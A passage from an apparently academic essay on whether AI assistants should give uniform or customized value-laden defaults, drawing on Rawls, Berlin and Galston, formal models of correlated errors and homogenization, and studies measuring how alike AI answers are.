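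Premise 1 is plainly true of an assistant that declares abortion wrong, but less clearly true of an Overton-pluralistic default, which surveys a range of views. Someone still has to decide which questions count as contested and which views to include, and a believer who thinks scripture has settled the matter may find even a fair survey misleading. But a complaint on that ground alone is weak. Rawls thought institutions could not affect every doctrine equally, and asked only that a state not aim to favor one. The premise is much stronger for practical advice, such as whether to forgive a brother's debt, because the assistant usually has to give some consideration priority.

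Many questions that people dispute don't count as contested in the sense this argument needs. Rawls describes public reasoning as relying on evidence and facts open to public view, so a default answer that puts the age of the Earth at about 4.5 billion years doesn't wrong a user whose church teaches otherwise.

Among more than a billion users, some will reject any given answer, but Premise 2 concerns only reasonable users. Rawls used "reasonable" as a moral term for people who offer others fair terms and accept the burdens of judgment. The argument therefore doesn't support a user who wants an assistant that denies other people's equal rights. Even a reasonable user who rejects an answer doesn't always have a grievance. Rawls expected Catholics who lose a fair vote on abortion to accept the law as legitimate and keep arguing against it. People who can do that can surely tolerate an assistant's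 answer they disagree with.

The comparison with law also helps the pluralists, though. A country has to have one abortion law, and much of Rawls's theory concerns how people who disagree can accept a single rule. A company doesn't have to give everyone the same advice about a brother's debt, so people have less reason to accept uniform advice.

### Whether a company owes its users neutrality

Rawls gives little direct support to premise 3. His principles of justice apply directly to the basic structure, which is a society's main institutions taken as one system. They apply only indirectly to the associations within it, among which he lists churches, universities, labor unions and business firms. For example, a church need not elect its bishops, but its members must be free to leave their faith. He also exempted newspapers, magazines, radio and television from public reason, his standard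 for political argument. On a plain reading, an AI company may give its assistant a secular or a Catholic outlook, just as a publisher may choose what to print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* supports the same conclusion, because it defines public reason as a requirement on rules presented as having authority over people, and an assistant's answers are not presented that way.

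This reading is harder to defend when the company is very large. Rawls did not exempt private life from justice, and he counted the family as part of the basic structure because it raises a society's future citizens. A company whose assistant helps hundreds of millions of people form their views, including some who are still at school, arguably has a comparable role. But the company can't fine or imprison anyone, and its users can leave. Leaving is harder once an assistant holds years of someone's history, though still much easier than emigrating.

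Even if a dominant assistant did belong to the basic structure, a duty of neutrality would not follow. Rawls wanted the law to protect the rights of wives and children and otherwise leave families room for their own life. He did not ask parents to be neutral between religions. The equivalent for AI companies would be rules that protect users' standing as citizens. Companies might have to describe their defaults honestly and let users move their data to a competitor, and competition law might have to ensure that competitors exist.

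A general duty of neutrality would also defeat the pluralists' purpose. It would apply even to a small firm that makes an assistant for observant Muslims, and the firm could comply only by giving up the product its customers want. So any such duty must depend on a company's share of users and on how few alternatives those users have.

Rawls's worry about corporate influence on politics applies better here. He wanted public deliberation "set free from the curse of money", because organized interests that pay for campaigns can distort debate or prevent it. If a company's default nudged hundreds of millions of people toward one party, its owners would gain far more political influence than other citizens, which would be objectionable even if the company had no duty to be neutral about religion or family life. Customization would be a poor remedy because it would help only the users who changed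 the setting, while a default that stayed out of elections would protect the rest.

The position changes when a government uses the assistant. A city that explains its housing benefits through a commercial model owes its residents public reasons, regardless of who trained the model.

Premise 3 therefore holds, at most, for a company so dominant that its users have no real alternative. Even that company would owe its users an alternative more than a neutral answer. The alternative could be a setting that changes the assistant's outlook or a good competitor.

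### Where citizens still need common reasons

Rawls also made demands on citizens that critics of divergence can use. He wanted people to follow what he called public reason when constitutional rights or basic justice are at stake, giving one another reasons that don't depend on a single comprehensive doctrine. This requirement applies to the public political forum, which consists of judges' decisions, the statements of officials and legislators, and the campaigns of candidates. In the background culture of churches, universities, clubs and other associations, people may argue from whatever they believe.

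Ordinary citizens have a lighter duty, to think about fundamental questions as if they were legislators and to hold officials to public reason. *Political Liberalism* extends the ideal to citizens' advocacy in the public forum and to their votes, in a passage that First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason* quotes to criticize. Rawls insisted that the duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech.

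Most uses of a customized assistant belong to what Rawls calls the background culture. Agnes may consult a Catholic assistant about her father, and a student may ask a Marxist assistant to critique her economics textbook. Rawls gives nobody a reason to object to these uses, even when the subject is political.

If a judge, however, drafts a ruling on who may marry with an assistant she has set to reason from Catholic natural law, the losing side may receive a justification it couldn't reasonably accept. A utilitarian assistant would raise the same problem, since Rawls counted secular moral philosophies as comprehensive doctrines too. Judges, ministry officials and legislative staff have good reason to use assistants that stay within public reason at work, whatever they use at home.

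Voters are a harder case. Rawls let people bring their doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also gave political reasons sufficient to support what they proposed. He called this condition the proviso. A woman moved by the parable of the Good Samaritan to support food aid may say so, and then argue that citizens can't use their freedoms without enough to eat. A customized assistant could help her find that second argument, but it could also make the proviso too easy to satisfy, because a language model can produce a public-sounding case for almost any conclusion in seconds. Rawls wanted people to vote for what they sincerely thought most reasonable.

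Citizens can follow public reason and still reach different answers. Rawls drew its content from a family of liberal conceptions of justice, which may rank the same political values differently, and he expected citizens who follow public reason to go on disagreeing about abortion. Two assistants could therefore give opposite advice on an abortion bill while both followed public reason. Citizens do need to share a sense of what can count as a reason between them. This partly answers the worry that divergence destroys the terms of public argument, since different conclusions leave that shared sense intact. Assistants could still damage it by teaching people to dismiss every reason from outside their own community.

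*Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* argues that free reasoning produces reasonable disagreement about most political issues too, and that the exceptions are few and highly abstract. If so, a default limited to common ground would include almost no positions on taxes or immigration. But even a few points of agreement can matter. The philosopher Michael Sandel argued that public reason could not justify siding with Abraham Lincoln against Stephen Douglas in their 1858 debates over slavery. Rawls replied that it plainly could, because slavery violates equal basic liberty.

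Critics of divergence can draw their most useful point from Rawls, who held that giving reasons to particular people and groups "here and there until all are covered" falls short of public justification. Suppose a government raises the retirement age, and each citizen's assistant explains the change in terms that citizen already accepts. A Catholic hears about solidarity between generations, a libertarian about lower taxes, and a socialist about protecting the poorest pensioners. All three may support the law, but they have no common account of what it is for, so they will find it hard to agree later on whether it has failed. Personalization alone could produce these three explanations, even if no user customized an assistant.

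Rawls added that harmony among doctrines is never permanent. He thought that if citizens stopped seeing the point of public reason, they could easily fall into bitterness and resentment. He gave no data for this prediction, which concerns people who no longer offer one another common reasons. Someone may use a Catholic or a socialist assistant to think in private and still offer such reasons in public. Whether using the assistant makes people less likely to do so is an empirical question.

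### If goods themselves conflict

The burdens of judgment explain disagreement mainly by how hard it is to judge well. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, traced disagreement to conflicts among values themselves. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that genuine goods such as liberty and equality can be incompatible, and that there is no common scale for ranking them. Even someone who knew everything would have to give up one good for another. Philosophers call this view value pluralism.

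In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), the American political theorist William Galston built a theory of politics on the idea that people can defend many different rankings of goods. He argues that the state therefore needs a strong reason to stop people from living by their own ranking. Galston calls the freedom to live by one's own sense of what gives life meaning or value "expressive liberty." This liberty extends to communities that put little value on individual choice, as long as their members can leave.

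A user who follows Rawls can object that a default is unfair to her even if its answer is true. Berlin's value pluralism supports a different objection, that the answer is false whenever it presents one ranking of goods as the only correct one. When Lena's assistant recommends the nursing home, it should tell her what she would lose, such as ordinary evenings with her father, and not only that the benefits outweigh the losses. A default that stated such losses would meet Berlin's objection without customization. An assistant set to a doctrine in which all true goods finally fit together would give answers that Berlin thought mistaken, so value pluralism can support a person's freedom to use that assistant but not the answers it gives.

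Value pluralism is also controversial, and many religious believers and utilitarians reject it. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that Rawls's approach has an advantage because the burdens of judgment don't rely on autonomy, skepticism or value pluralism. A company that based its defaults on Berlin's philosophy would favor one side of a reasonable dispute.

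Value pluralism does not automatically support free choice either. If liberty is only one good among several, a community may rank solidarity above it and prefer that all its members use the same assistant. The British philosopher John Gray raised this objection against Berlin. Galston answers by presuming in favor of expressive liberty and insisting on a right to leave, which protects such a community more firmly than Mill's argument does. If a parish's assistant never presents the other side, Mill's case for it weakens but Galston's does not, provided parishioners can really leave. That is doubtful for someone whose family and job both depend on the parish.

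### Designs that assume lasting disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. They base their own approach to AI design on the assumption that disagreement is permanent, and ask how people can live together despite it. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

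Their evidence is that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. The axiom concerns ideal conditions that have never existed, so this doesn't refute it. But the evidence is enough for a designer, who has to build for actual people. The axiom may also have fewer adherents than they suggest, because a researcher can try to give an AI system the values that people already share without believing that reasoning would lead everyone to the same ones.

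Leibo and colleagues propose replacing alignment with human values with appropriateness, which means behaving as a particular setting requires. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from one for a company's technical support. Because designers often don't know where people will use an assistant, they choose a default bland enough for the least forgiving setting. Leibo and colleagues argue, using examples rather than measurements, that a specialized system would serve people better than a universal one with the same abilities.

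They offer four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding** means giving the system information about its surroundings, such as the region, people's social roles and local holidays.
- **Community customization** means letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within "broader societal constraints".
- **Continual adaptation** means that the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
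- **Polycentric governance** means spreading decisions over many overlapping centers of authority, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators. The phrase comes from the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom.

Community customization is a deliberate choice, but contextual grounding and continual adaptation mostly produce personalization, so arguments from free choice don't cover them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that grounding needs personal data, and they call for protections such as processing it on the user's device. Adaptation also creates a problem for dissenters, because a system that learns from approval and disapproval will tend to learn the norms of whoever gives most of the feedback. A girl who rejects her community's view of what women may do could then get that view whenever she asks the system about it.

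The group also go further than Rawls by holding that what people call facts depends on norms of evidence that vary between cultures, so they don't assume that people will converge on any kind of question. They still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from disputes between incompatible worldviews. But they think people can't reliably tell, from inside their own culture, which of their moral rules others could accept. This makes it unclear who would decide which kind of dispute is involved when a community wants its assistant to give the community's own account of vaccines. Rawls's appeal to publicly available evidence gives a designer more guidance.

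Rawls would also object to the account of stability given by Leibo and colleagues, who think a society can hold together through respect for its procedures, but also through coercion, self-interest or habit. Rawls called a peace based on self-interest a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who tolerated each other though each would have imposed its faith if it could. A market with many assistants might be a truce of this kind. If companies offer many outlooks only because no group of customers is large enough to dictate one, a merger or a change in public mood could end the variety. Leibo and colleagues can reply that real societies have always depended on mixed motives, and the historical record largely supports this.

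### A market in values and the rules it needs

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose a set of institutions for polycentric governance. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they too speak only for themselves. They argue that AI research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also help people to flourish, in ways that users and communities define for themselves. They think central control may be workable for safety but would end in paternalism or authoritarianism if applied to flourishing, because knowledge of what makes a life go well is local and scattered.

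They object mainly to how companies now build assistants. The institution that trains a model gives it one framework of values before anyone else can adapt it, so every later version starts from the same place. They want several different base models and an open market in layers of values added on top. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, or a user could download a free-speech module from the American advocacy group FIRE. Online communities could have councils that set how strict their assistants are, much as volunteer moderators do for forums. Members who disliked their group's values could copy the layer, change it and leave.

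This proposal suits ordinary users better than one that expects everyone to write careful instructions. It also doesn't rely on a dominant company to be neutral, since users could get their AI's values from another source. But Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few such institutions have run at scale. Two or three popular packages could attract most users, as happens with many digital products, and sellers would have an incentive to flatter their customers.

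A further objection is that a design for disagreement still needs rules that people agree on. Both proposals accept this. Leibo and colleagues say that coexistence often depends on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. Laukkonen and colleagues want safety constraints, auditors, arbitration between agents with different values, and shared technical protocols. Without these protocols, they expect the system to break up into groups that can't communicate. They also want values that "at the very least do not preclude" liberty and pluralism, and they admit that some cultures reject liberty and pluralism and that no design can be neutral on the matter.

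The two papers defend their common rules differently. Leibo and colleagues defend them as practical tools for preventing destructive conflict. That gives a group a reason to comply only while it needs peace, and a group strong enough to win a conflict needs it less. Laukkonen and colleagues appeal more directly to liberty, a moral commitment that resembles Rawls's. Rawls's defense gives anyone willing to treat others as equals a reason to comply, however strong they are, but he accepted that it won't persuade the unwilling.

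Agreement on rules may still be easier to reach than agreement on how to live. People who will never agree about the afterlife might agree that an assistant must disclose who set its outlook, but other rules will divide them. Suppose a parish wants to lock its assistant's outlook for its teenage members, and a sixteen-year-old wants to unlock it. Polycentric governance gives the parish, the user, the platform and the regulator each a role, but somebody has to decide which of them prevails, and reasonable people disagree about how much authority a church should have over a sixteen-year-old. If that decision is a law, Rawls's test applies fully. Leibo and colleagues would leave the most basic safety rules to the company that trains the base model, so part of the chokepoint would remain.

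## Formal models of shared and personalized AI

Personas that run on one base model share its mistakes. Formal models can show when these shared mistakes cause harm that separate assistants would avoid, but the results apply to real users only to the extent that the assumptions do.

### Correlated errors

Suppose five members of a town committee vote on a factual question with two possible answers, such as whether a new bus line would cost more than it earns. Each votes as her assistant advises, and each assistant is wrong 20 percent of the time. If the assistants err independently, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err at once:

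$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

The committee then gets the answer wrong 5.8 percent of the time. If all five members use the same assistant, they are all wrong together, and the committee errs 20 percent of the time.

On average, one in five members is misled, whether the committee shares one assistant or each member uses a separate one. Separate assistants leave at least one member wrong about two-thirds of the time, but they seldom mislead a majority, which helps only because the committee votes. People who use different assistants and never compare answers, by voting or by talking, are no better off than people who share one.

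The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. Assistants that share a base model but have different personas are only partly independent. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies a standard model of partial dependence, in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability $\pi$ and otherwise uses her own judgment. When the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is $\pi^2$.

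Suppose the base model is the leader and each of the five customized assistants follows it half the time ($\pi = 0.5$). The correlation between assistants is then only 0.25, but the committee errs 14.3 percent of the time, so more than half the benefit of separate assistants is lost. A bigger committee would not help. With voters who are right 80 percent of the time, the condition Karge uses guarantees a reliable majority in a large group only if $\pi$ is below 0.375. At $\pi = 0.5$, a very large electorate is wrong whenever the base model is wrong, which is 20 percent of the time, the same error rate as a single assistant. A hundred personas may therefore protect a public much less than their number suggests.

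Assistants can also lose their value to the group by repeating what their users already believe, because the committee then votes as it would have without them. If four members picked up the same mistake from the same news story, flattering assistants will confirm it, even if a different company trained each one.

People who compare answers will often find that their assistants disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often someone who consults several independent advisers will see at least two on each side. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the user sees such a split about 61 percent of the time. Disagreement among assistants on a factual question therefore doesn't by itself show that the public no longer knows the facts.

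Close splits deserve some caution. If fourteen advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is eight to six. Unanimity can mislead people more seriously. When five independent assistants with 80 percent accuracy all agree, they are right 99.9 percent of the time. Five copies of one such assistant always agree, but they are right only 80 percent of the time. A user who sees only the matching answers can't tell whether the assistants are independent.

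Computer scientists call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a region that plants a single crop. Formal study of the concept began with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the concern to systems that look different but share components, such as training data. They hypothesize that sharing components leads to more uniform outcomes for the people affected.

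*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers act on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. This result weakens the case for general alarm about monoculture, but a limit on total losses does not protect an individual applicant from being rejected by every employer for the same reason.

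### Homogenization by shrinkage

The models discussed so far assume that one answer is correct. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model tasks that have no single correct output because users want different things. Their model is therefore more relevant to advice about how to live, although their own examples are mostly about writing. They show that an assistant can make people's outputs more alike even if it makes no mistakes and tries to give every user exactly what she wants.

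The reason is that an assistant that knows little about a user does best by answering near the average. Suppose parents ask how strict to be with a teenager. Let $\theta$ be the strictness a parent would prefer, measured so that the average parent is at 0 and the variance is 1. The assistant doesn't observe $\theta$. It gets a noisy signal $s=\theta+\varepsilon$ from what the parent writes, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $v$. If preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is

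$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+v}\,s.$$

The assistant shrinks the signal toward the average, and it shrinks a vague signal more than a clear one. Since the signal has variance $1+v$, the variance of the advice across parents is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta})=\left(\frac{1}{1+v}\right)^2(1+v)=\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

Made-up values illustrate the size of the effect. With a noise variance of 1, the variance of the advice is 0.5, half that of the parents' preferences. Lowering the noise variance to 0.25 raises the variance of the advice to 0.8. A parent whose preference is at 2 gets advice that averages 1 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

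Some of the remaining variety comes from misunderstanding. In the first case, real differences between parents account for only 0.25 of the 0.5, and noise accounts for the rest. In the second, they account for 0.64 of the 0.8. So finding plenty of variety in assistants' answers doesn't establish that users are getting the answers they want.

In the full model, users decide how much to tell the assistant. Explaining takes effort, and doing the task alone takes a fixed amount of effort. Castro and colleagues find that people with common preferences accept the default output without explaining what they want. People with less common preferences explain themselves, and those with the rarest preferences may find it easier to work without AI. Users whose preferences are just close enough to the average to accept the default get the output furthest from what they wanted. Someone with slightly unusual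 views on discipline may therefore end up with text that reflects her views less well than someone with very unusual views, who would have objected to the first answer.

Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do. This loss of variety grows with the effort needed to explain what one wants, and disappears as that effort approaches zero. They name custom instructions as one way to reduce that effort, which gives pluralists a formal argument for customization. But in this model only the information the AI receives matters, so an assistant that silently collected the same information from a user's old conversations would preserve variety equally well. Someone who prefers customization because the user chose it needs Mill's reasons as well.

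The model also makes the worry about slanted defaults more precise. Suppose a company's default is slightly to the right of the average user. Nearly half of users gain because the default moves closer to them, and the rest lose by almost the same total amount. Average satisfaction hardly changes, so a company that tracked only satisfaction could miss the slant. But the slant changes what people produce. Users who accept the default adopt the whole slant, and users who explain themselves correct only part of it. Society's output never shifts by more than the slant, but the shift approaches that limit when explaining oneself and working alone are both very burdensome.

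Castro and colleagues find that when an AI's default leaves out unusual views, people with unusual preferences bear nearly all of the loss, while people with common preferences gain little because they would have accepted the default anyway. When everyone uses the AI, training it to expect somewhat more unusual preferences than the population has can raise average satisfaction. The calculation leaves out any benefit from blocking dangerous requests.

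The loss of variety can also build up over time if companies train each new AI on text that people wrote with the previous one. Training on more uniform text fits the AI to more uniform users, so it shrinks their signals further. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral" and show that its outcome depends on the people with the rarest preferences. If everyone has to use the AI and no preference lies beyond some fixed limit, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, outputs never become identical in finite time, though their variety may still fade.

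If people can work without AI with finite effort, variety never falls below some positive level, because people with unusual preferences eventually stop using the AI and their work enters the next training set. Companies can also affect variety by choosing the training data. In one simulation, adding work from the 1 percent of people with the most extreme preferences kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, while adding work from the half of the population closest to the average kept it at only 0.05. A small community with unusual views that writes for itself may therefore preserve more variety in future assistants than a much larger group of typical users.

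These results depend on users already knowing what they want and never changing their preferences. That describes a journalist with a settled style reasonably well, but not Agnes, who may not know whether she wants to take in her father until she has talked about it for months. The assistant can't be faithful to a preference she hasn't formed yet, and its early answers may help form one. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that if AI output changed people's preferences, the effect could compound.

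The number of different assistants people use also matters. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) predicts that when all users rely on the same AI and it strongly influences the text, the stories people write with AI help become less varied as adoption grows. With a mix of AIs, most of the variety remains. An AI that many people use lightly can have as large an effect as one that few people use heavily. Variety also depended more on how much the AI's writing differed from people's than on how much its own outputs differed from one another. Much of the loss in variety can therefore remain even when a market offers many assistants.

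### A community searching for good answers

Nobody in the shrinkage model learns from anyone else, but such learning is central to the simulations by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*. The researchers used them to study how AI affects a community of scientists who look for good research methods and copy one another's successes.

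Their simulated scientists, called agents, each make 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and research practices, which gives about a million possible combinations. Each combination has a score, and the effect of any choice on the score depends on five of the others. For example, a method of analysis may be excellent with one kind of data and useless with another. Modelers call this an NK landscape and think of the score as height. $N$ is the number of choices, and $K$ is the number of other choices that each depends on.

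An agent who changes one choice at a time and keeps only the improvements will stop when no single change helps. There may still be a far better combination that she could reach only by changing several choices at once.

The community has 100 agents connected in a network, each with 20 choices to make. In each round, an agent either copies her most successful neighbor, if that improves her score, or changes one of her choices at random and keeps the change if it helps. Agents with AI can sometimes query it instead, and it gives advice on four of the 20 choices. The shared AI gives any user the four choices of a highly successful agent. The personalized AI tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommends the one that works best with the user's other 16 choices.

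O'Brien and colleagues studied two roles for the AI. As an "oracle" it summarizes what others have found, so a query replaces copying a neighbor. As a "quant" it analyzes complex data, so a query replaces the agent's own exploration. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared communities with the shared AI, with the personalized AI, with no AI, and with the personalized AI for only half the agents. Agents who had the opportunity to query the AI had a 25 percent chance of doing so in the "rare" condition and a 75 percent chance in the "frequent" one.

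| Role and frequency of queries | Best community in the long run | How the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, rare | Personalized AI for all | Shared AI did well early, then settled on a poorer solution |
| Oracle, frequent | Personalized AI for half | Personalized AI for all also settled on a poorer solution |
| Quant, rare | Personalized AI for all | Personalized AI for half came close behind; shared AI did worst |
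| Quant, frequent | Personalized AI for half | No AI came next, ahead of personalized AI for all; shared AI did worst |

Personalization helps when agents rarely query the AI, because the advice fits each agent's other choices and differs between agents. It raises scores quickly in the early rounds. Later the personalized AI has little left to improve, but each query still takes up a round that the agent could have spent exploring. When agents query it often, the community therefore stops improving too soon. When only half the agents have access, the other half keep exploring, and those with access can copy what the others find.

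As an exception to this pattern, frequent queries to the personalized AI became beneficial when O'Brien and colleagues made each choice depend on ten others instead of five. The results of single changes are a poor guide on such a rugged landscape, so advice on four choices at once stays useful for longer.

The result for the community with half access supports Hedoin's skepticism about everyone adopting AI at once. In the shrinkage model, too, the people who preserve variety include some who work without AI. But the simulation does not support the view of some pluralists that everyone should ideally have a personalized assistant. It favors a society in which many people don't use one, or at least don't use it often.

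### Why temporary variety helps

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman modeled the mechanism behind these results, using agents that copied their neighbors at different rates on an NK landscape. As O'Brien and colleagues summarize it, frequent copying raised scores in the short term but lowered them in the long term. Good solutions spread quickly, so the agents settled on the same peak before any of them had found a higher one. A shared AI has a similar effect because it lets agents copy people far beyond their neighbors.

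The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found a related tradeoff in a model of scientists who learn from experimental results. In some cases, a community in the model is more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, though it takes longer to reach the right conclusion. When results are shared widely, a few misleading early ones can persuade everyone to abandon the better theory.

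Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, gave a name to the process in which a community pursues rival theories for long enough to find the best one and then agrees on it. In his model, rival theories lasted longer when scientists shared less information or started with extreme beliefs, which take a lot of evidence to shift. Either method worked alone, but with both together the scientists never converged on the truth. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other mechanisms, such as noisy communication and sparse social networks, help groups in the same way.

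Customized assistants could create both of Zollman's conditions. Someone who works through a question privately with her assistant hears less of what her neighbors have learned, and an assistant that always argues from one creed may make her initial belief harder to shift. If the question has a right answer, the community may then stay divided after the evidence should have settled it. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends lasting divergence on the ground that diversity helps people find the truth, but much less of a problem for Mill, who didn't defend lasting divergence.

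### Advice that fits the person

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, who also worked on the 2025 simulation, present a more detailed version in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026). The AI can advise on ten of the 20 choices, and each agent has the expertise to explore only some of the choices alone. For the ten choices it can advise on, the shared AI recommends the settings of the most successful agent in the whole community.

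The shared AI reduced the diversity of the agents' practices by 25 percent on average. It still improved the community's final score when the AI's half of the problem was nearly independent of the other half and agents used it in moderation, especially if their own expertise was narrow. Otherwise it was useless or harmful. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried an AI that drew its advice at random from the top tenth of agents. This added variety, but it helped only where the two halves of the problem were easy to separate, because on other problems the advice still didn't fit the user's situation. An AI that worked out the best single change for each user helped across a much broader range of problems.

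By analogy, uniform advice should work well for self-contained questions, such as how to file a tax form. It should work badly when the right answer depends on the rest of a person's life, such as when a daughter is deciding who will care for her father. Randomly varied advice would be no better for her. This is probably the best support that formal models offer for tailoring advice to people, and it doesn't depend on moral disagreement.

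Unlike real systems, the personalized AI in the simulation has complete information about each user's situation and the effect of every possible change. Adding occasional bad recommendations in a further test lowered its performance slightly but didn't change the pattern. The simulated agents can also tell immediately whether a recommendation would help, and they reject it if it wouldn't, while a real user may follow bad advice for years before finding out.

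The agents also have no beliefs that could be false, so they can't suffer from confirmation bias, and the simulation can't show whether personalization polarizes a community. These omitted effects are critics' main objections to personalized assistants. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge the omissions and warn readers not to take their results as an optimistic endorsement of personalization.

### Where moral disagreement differs

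The agents in these landscape simulations all score solutions on the same scale. They start in different places and take different routes, but a solution that scores 0.9 for one agent would score 0.9 for any other that adopted it in full. Agnes and Lena may have no such common scale, because Agnes's exhausting year with her father may be a success by Catholic standards and a warning by Lena's.

A modeler could give each woman her own landscape. Uniform advice would look worse, because the best choice for one might be bad for the other. But copying a successful neighbor would also become risky, and in these models the community benefits from variety through copying. The average score used to compare communities would also no longer have a clear meaning. People could learn from one another's experiments in living, as Mill hoped, only if their landscapes overlapped, so that some of what works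 for Agnes would also work for Lena. Rawls's case for tolerating divergence doesn't require this overlap, because it doesn't depend on anyone learning.

The simulations also assume that inquiry naturally ends in agreement. In the 2026 version, nearly all communities had settled on a single solution by the end, and diversity mattered only because it delayed agreement until someone had found a better solution. Rawls thought free people would never reach such agreement about religion or the good life. Continued disagreement on such questions isn't a failure, so a model of them shouldn't score communities by how well they converge.

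Even where a common scale exists, real people learn from each other less easily than the agents in the model do. An agent sees exactly what her neighbors chose and how those choices scored, while Lena can only guess which decision made Agnes tired.

Many moral decisions involve factual questions, though, and the models apply directly to those. If Agnes's and Lena's assistants make the same mistake about how often old men fall on the stairs, it can hurt both fathers, however different the values the women have set.

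## Measurements of how alike AI answers are

Pluralists who warn against uniform defaults assume that different assistants have similar defaults. If rival assistants gave clearly different advice, people could get variety by switching between them, and customization would matter less. The model by Castro and colleagues explains why one assistant's answers might bunch around the average. Only measurement can show whether real assistants do this, and whether competing ones bunch in the same place. So far researchers have measured the wording and ideas of short texts far more than values.

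### The hivemind study

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and used 100 as test prompts. A typical prompt, such as one asking for a motto for a social media page about success, had many possible good answers. The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, at settings that added some randomness to the selection among likely next words.

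They compared the answers with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j}{\|\mathbf{z}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{z}_j\|}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues mostly reported how often scores passed 0.7 or 0.8.

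When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired answers to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, described a line of iPhone cases in several of the same phrases. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote identical mottos.

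Rewording a prompt made little difference to how similar the answers were. In a test of 30 prompts on 42 models, answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, and answers to paraphrases averaged 0.78. People who ask for the same thing in their own words may therefore get much the same answer.

In one example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

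### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

An embedding model could score two answers as very similar even though they recommend opposite things. For example, one assistant might advise a daughter to take in her widowed father, while another advises her to find him a nursing home. Both answers will probably mention his safety, her job, the cost of care and her guilt, in a few sympathetic paragraphs. A high similarity score therefore means little until someone has measured how high the scores go for answers that recommend different things.

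Answers to unrelated prompts can't provide that baseline. A motto and a paragraph about oxygen differ in topic, vocabulary and form, so two answers to the same prompt will look alike by comparison, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from answers that the original team had shared. They looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To do this, they used an algorithm that groups answers by their embeddings for 50 prompts, and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea of each answer for 15 prompts.

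By either method, a typical pair of answers with different ideas scored just above 0.7. The share of such pairs that passed the 0.8 threshold was 20 percent using the labels and 32 percent using the algorithm. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea.

The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 about 61 percent of the time, two to three times as often. The 61 percent figure comes from a test with min-p sampling, a method of choosing words that its inventors claim increases variety. The original study's figures for ordinary settings were at least as high. Some excess similarity therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

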